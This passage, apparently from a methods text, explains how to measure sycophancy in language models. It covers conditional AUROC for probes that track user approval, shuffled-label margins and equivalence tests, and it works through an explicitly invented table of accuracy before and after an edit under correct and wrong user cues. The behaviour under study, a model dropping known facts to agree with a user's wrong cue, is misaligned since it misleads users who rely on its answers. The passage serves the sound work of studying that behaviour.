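If users are usually right, a probe can predict approval from truth alone. He and colleagues show that knowing only whether each claim is true gives an AUROC of

½ + |π₁ − π₀| / 2

where π₁ is the share of true claims among approved claims and π₀ the share among disapproved ones. In the earlier worked example, these shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so truth alone gives 0.8.

Conditional AUROC avoids the problem by comparing only claims of the same truth value:

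AUROC_cond = v₁ · AUROC(true claims) + v₀ · AUROC(false claims)

The weights v₁ and v₀ sum to 1 and are proportional to the number of ways to pair an approved claim with a disapproved one in each group. Suppose users approve of 450 true claims and disapprove of 50, and approve of 200 false claims and disapprove of 300. That gives 22,500 pairs of true claims and 60,000 pairs of false ones, so the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the probe's AUROC is 0.9 on true claims and 0.5 on false ones, the conditional AUROC is only 0.61. The tester should report both groups as well as the average, because the average can hide a large leak in one of them.

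An overall AUROC above the level that truth alone allows proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't rule it out. In He and colleagues' radiographs, the diagnosis alone predicted a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, their classifiers scored 0.804 overall, which is below that level, but they could still detect the tube when the diagnosis was known. TC-LEACE looked worse overall, at 0.857, although its conditional leakage was almost the same.

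The crossed design makes approval independent of truth, so a probe can't predict approval from truth alone. The tester should still measure true and false statements separately, because a representation of only whether the user is mistaken predicts approval within each group but not across both combined. Small samples can also push the score above 0.5 by chance. Repeating the measurement with shuffled approval labels shows by how much, and He and colleagues used this method to set a margin of about 0.08 for the radiographs.

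### An invented example

The following results are invented. Each cell is based on one answer to each of 1,000 questions. The 95% margins of sampling error are ±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/1000), where p is the accuracy.

| Questions | User's cue | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | 95% ± 1.4 | 93% ± 1.6 |
| Known | Correct | 99% ± 0.6 | 93% ± 1.6 |
| Known | Wrong | 60% ± 3.0 | 91% ± 1.8 |
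| Unsure | None | 50% ± 3.1 | 50% ± 3.1 |
| Unsure | Correct | 80% ± 2.5 | 52% ± 3.1 |

These numbers strongly support the claim that the edit reduced sycophancy on known facts. A wrong cue lowered accuracy by 35 points (± 3.3) before the edit and by 2 points (± 2.4) after it. The margin for a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

It is unclear whether the edit damaged the model's knowledge. Accuracy without a cue fell by 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the true change could be anywhere from no loss to a loss of about 4 points.

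Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so invariance needs a stricter test. The tester should decide in advance how large an effect is acceptable, then check whether the 90% interval for the effect lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the edited model passes for wrong cues on known facts, where the interval runs from 0 to 4 points, but not for correct cues on unsure questions, where it runs from −1.7 to 5.7.

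A model can pass this test even if the cue changes many of its answers, because the test compares only averages. The 2-point fall on known facts could mean that the wrong cue made 30 answers wrong and 10 right, or that it made 60 wrong and 40 right, in which case 10% of answers changed. Both cells use the same questions, so the tester can count these changes directly and compare them with the number of answers that change when the model answers the neutral prompt twice.

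The results refute the claim that the edited model still benefits from good suggestions as much as before. On questions the model was unsure about, a correct cue raised accuracy by 30 points (± 4.0) before the edit and by only 2 points (± 4.4) after it. A test with only wrong cues on known facts would have shown the improvement from 60% to 91% and missed this loss.

As with consistency training, whether the edit improves accuracy in use depends on how often users are right. On known facts where the user states an opinion, it helps as long as users are right less than about 84% of the time. We can't tell from the table whether it helps on questions the model is unsure about, because the table has no results for wrong cues on those questions.

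Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard for whether an update is warranted, but note that the necessary probabilities are usually unknown. A tester can supply one of them by stating in the prompt how often the user has been right. If that rate is 80%, each question has two options, and the model chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy should be 80% after a correct cue on questions it is unsure about and about 83% after a wrong cue on facts it knows, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The original model meets the 80% standard but gives the user too much weight on known facts. The edited model gives the user too little weight in both cases.
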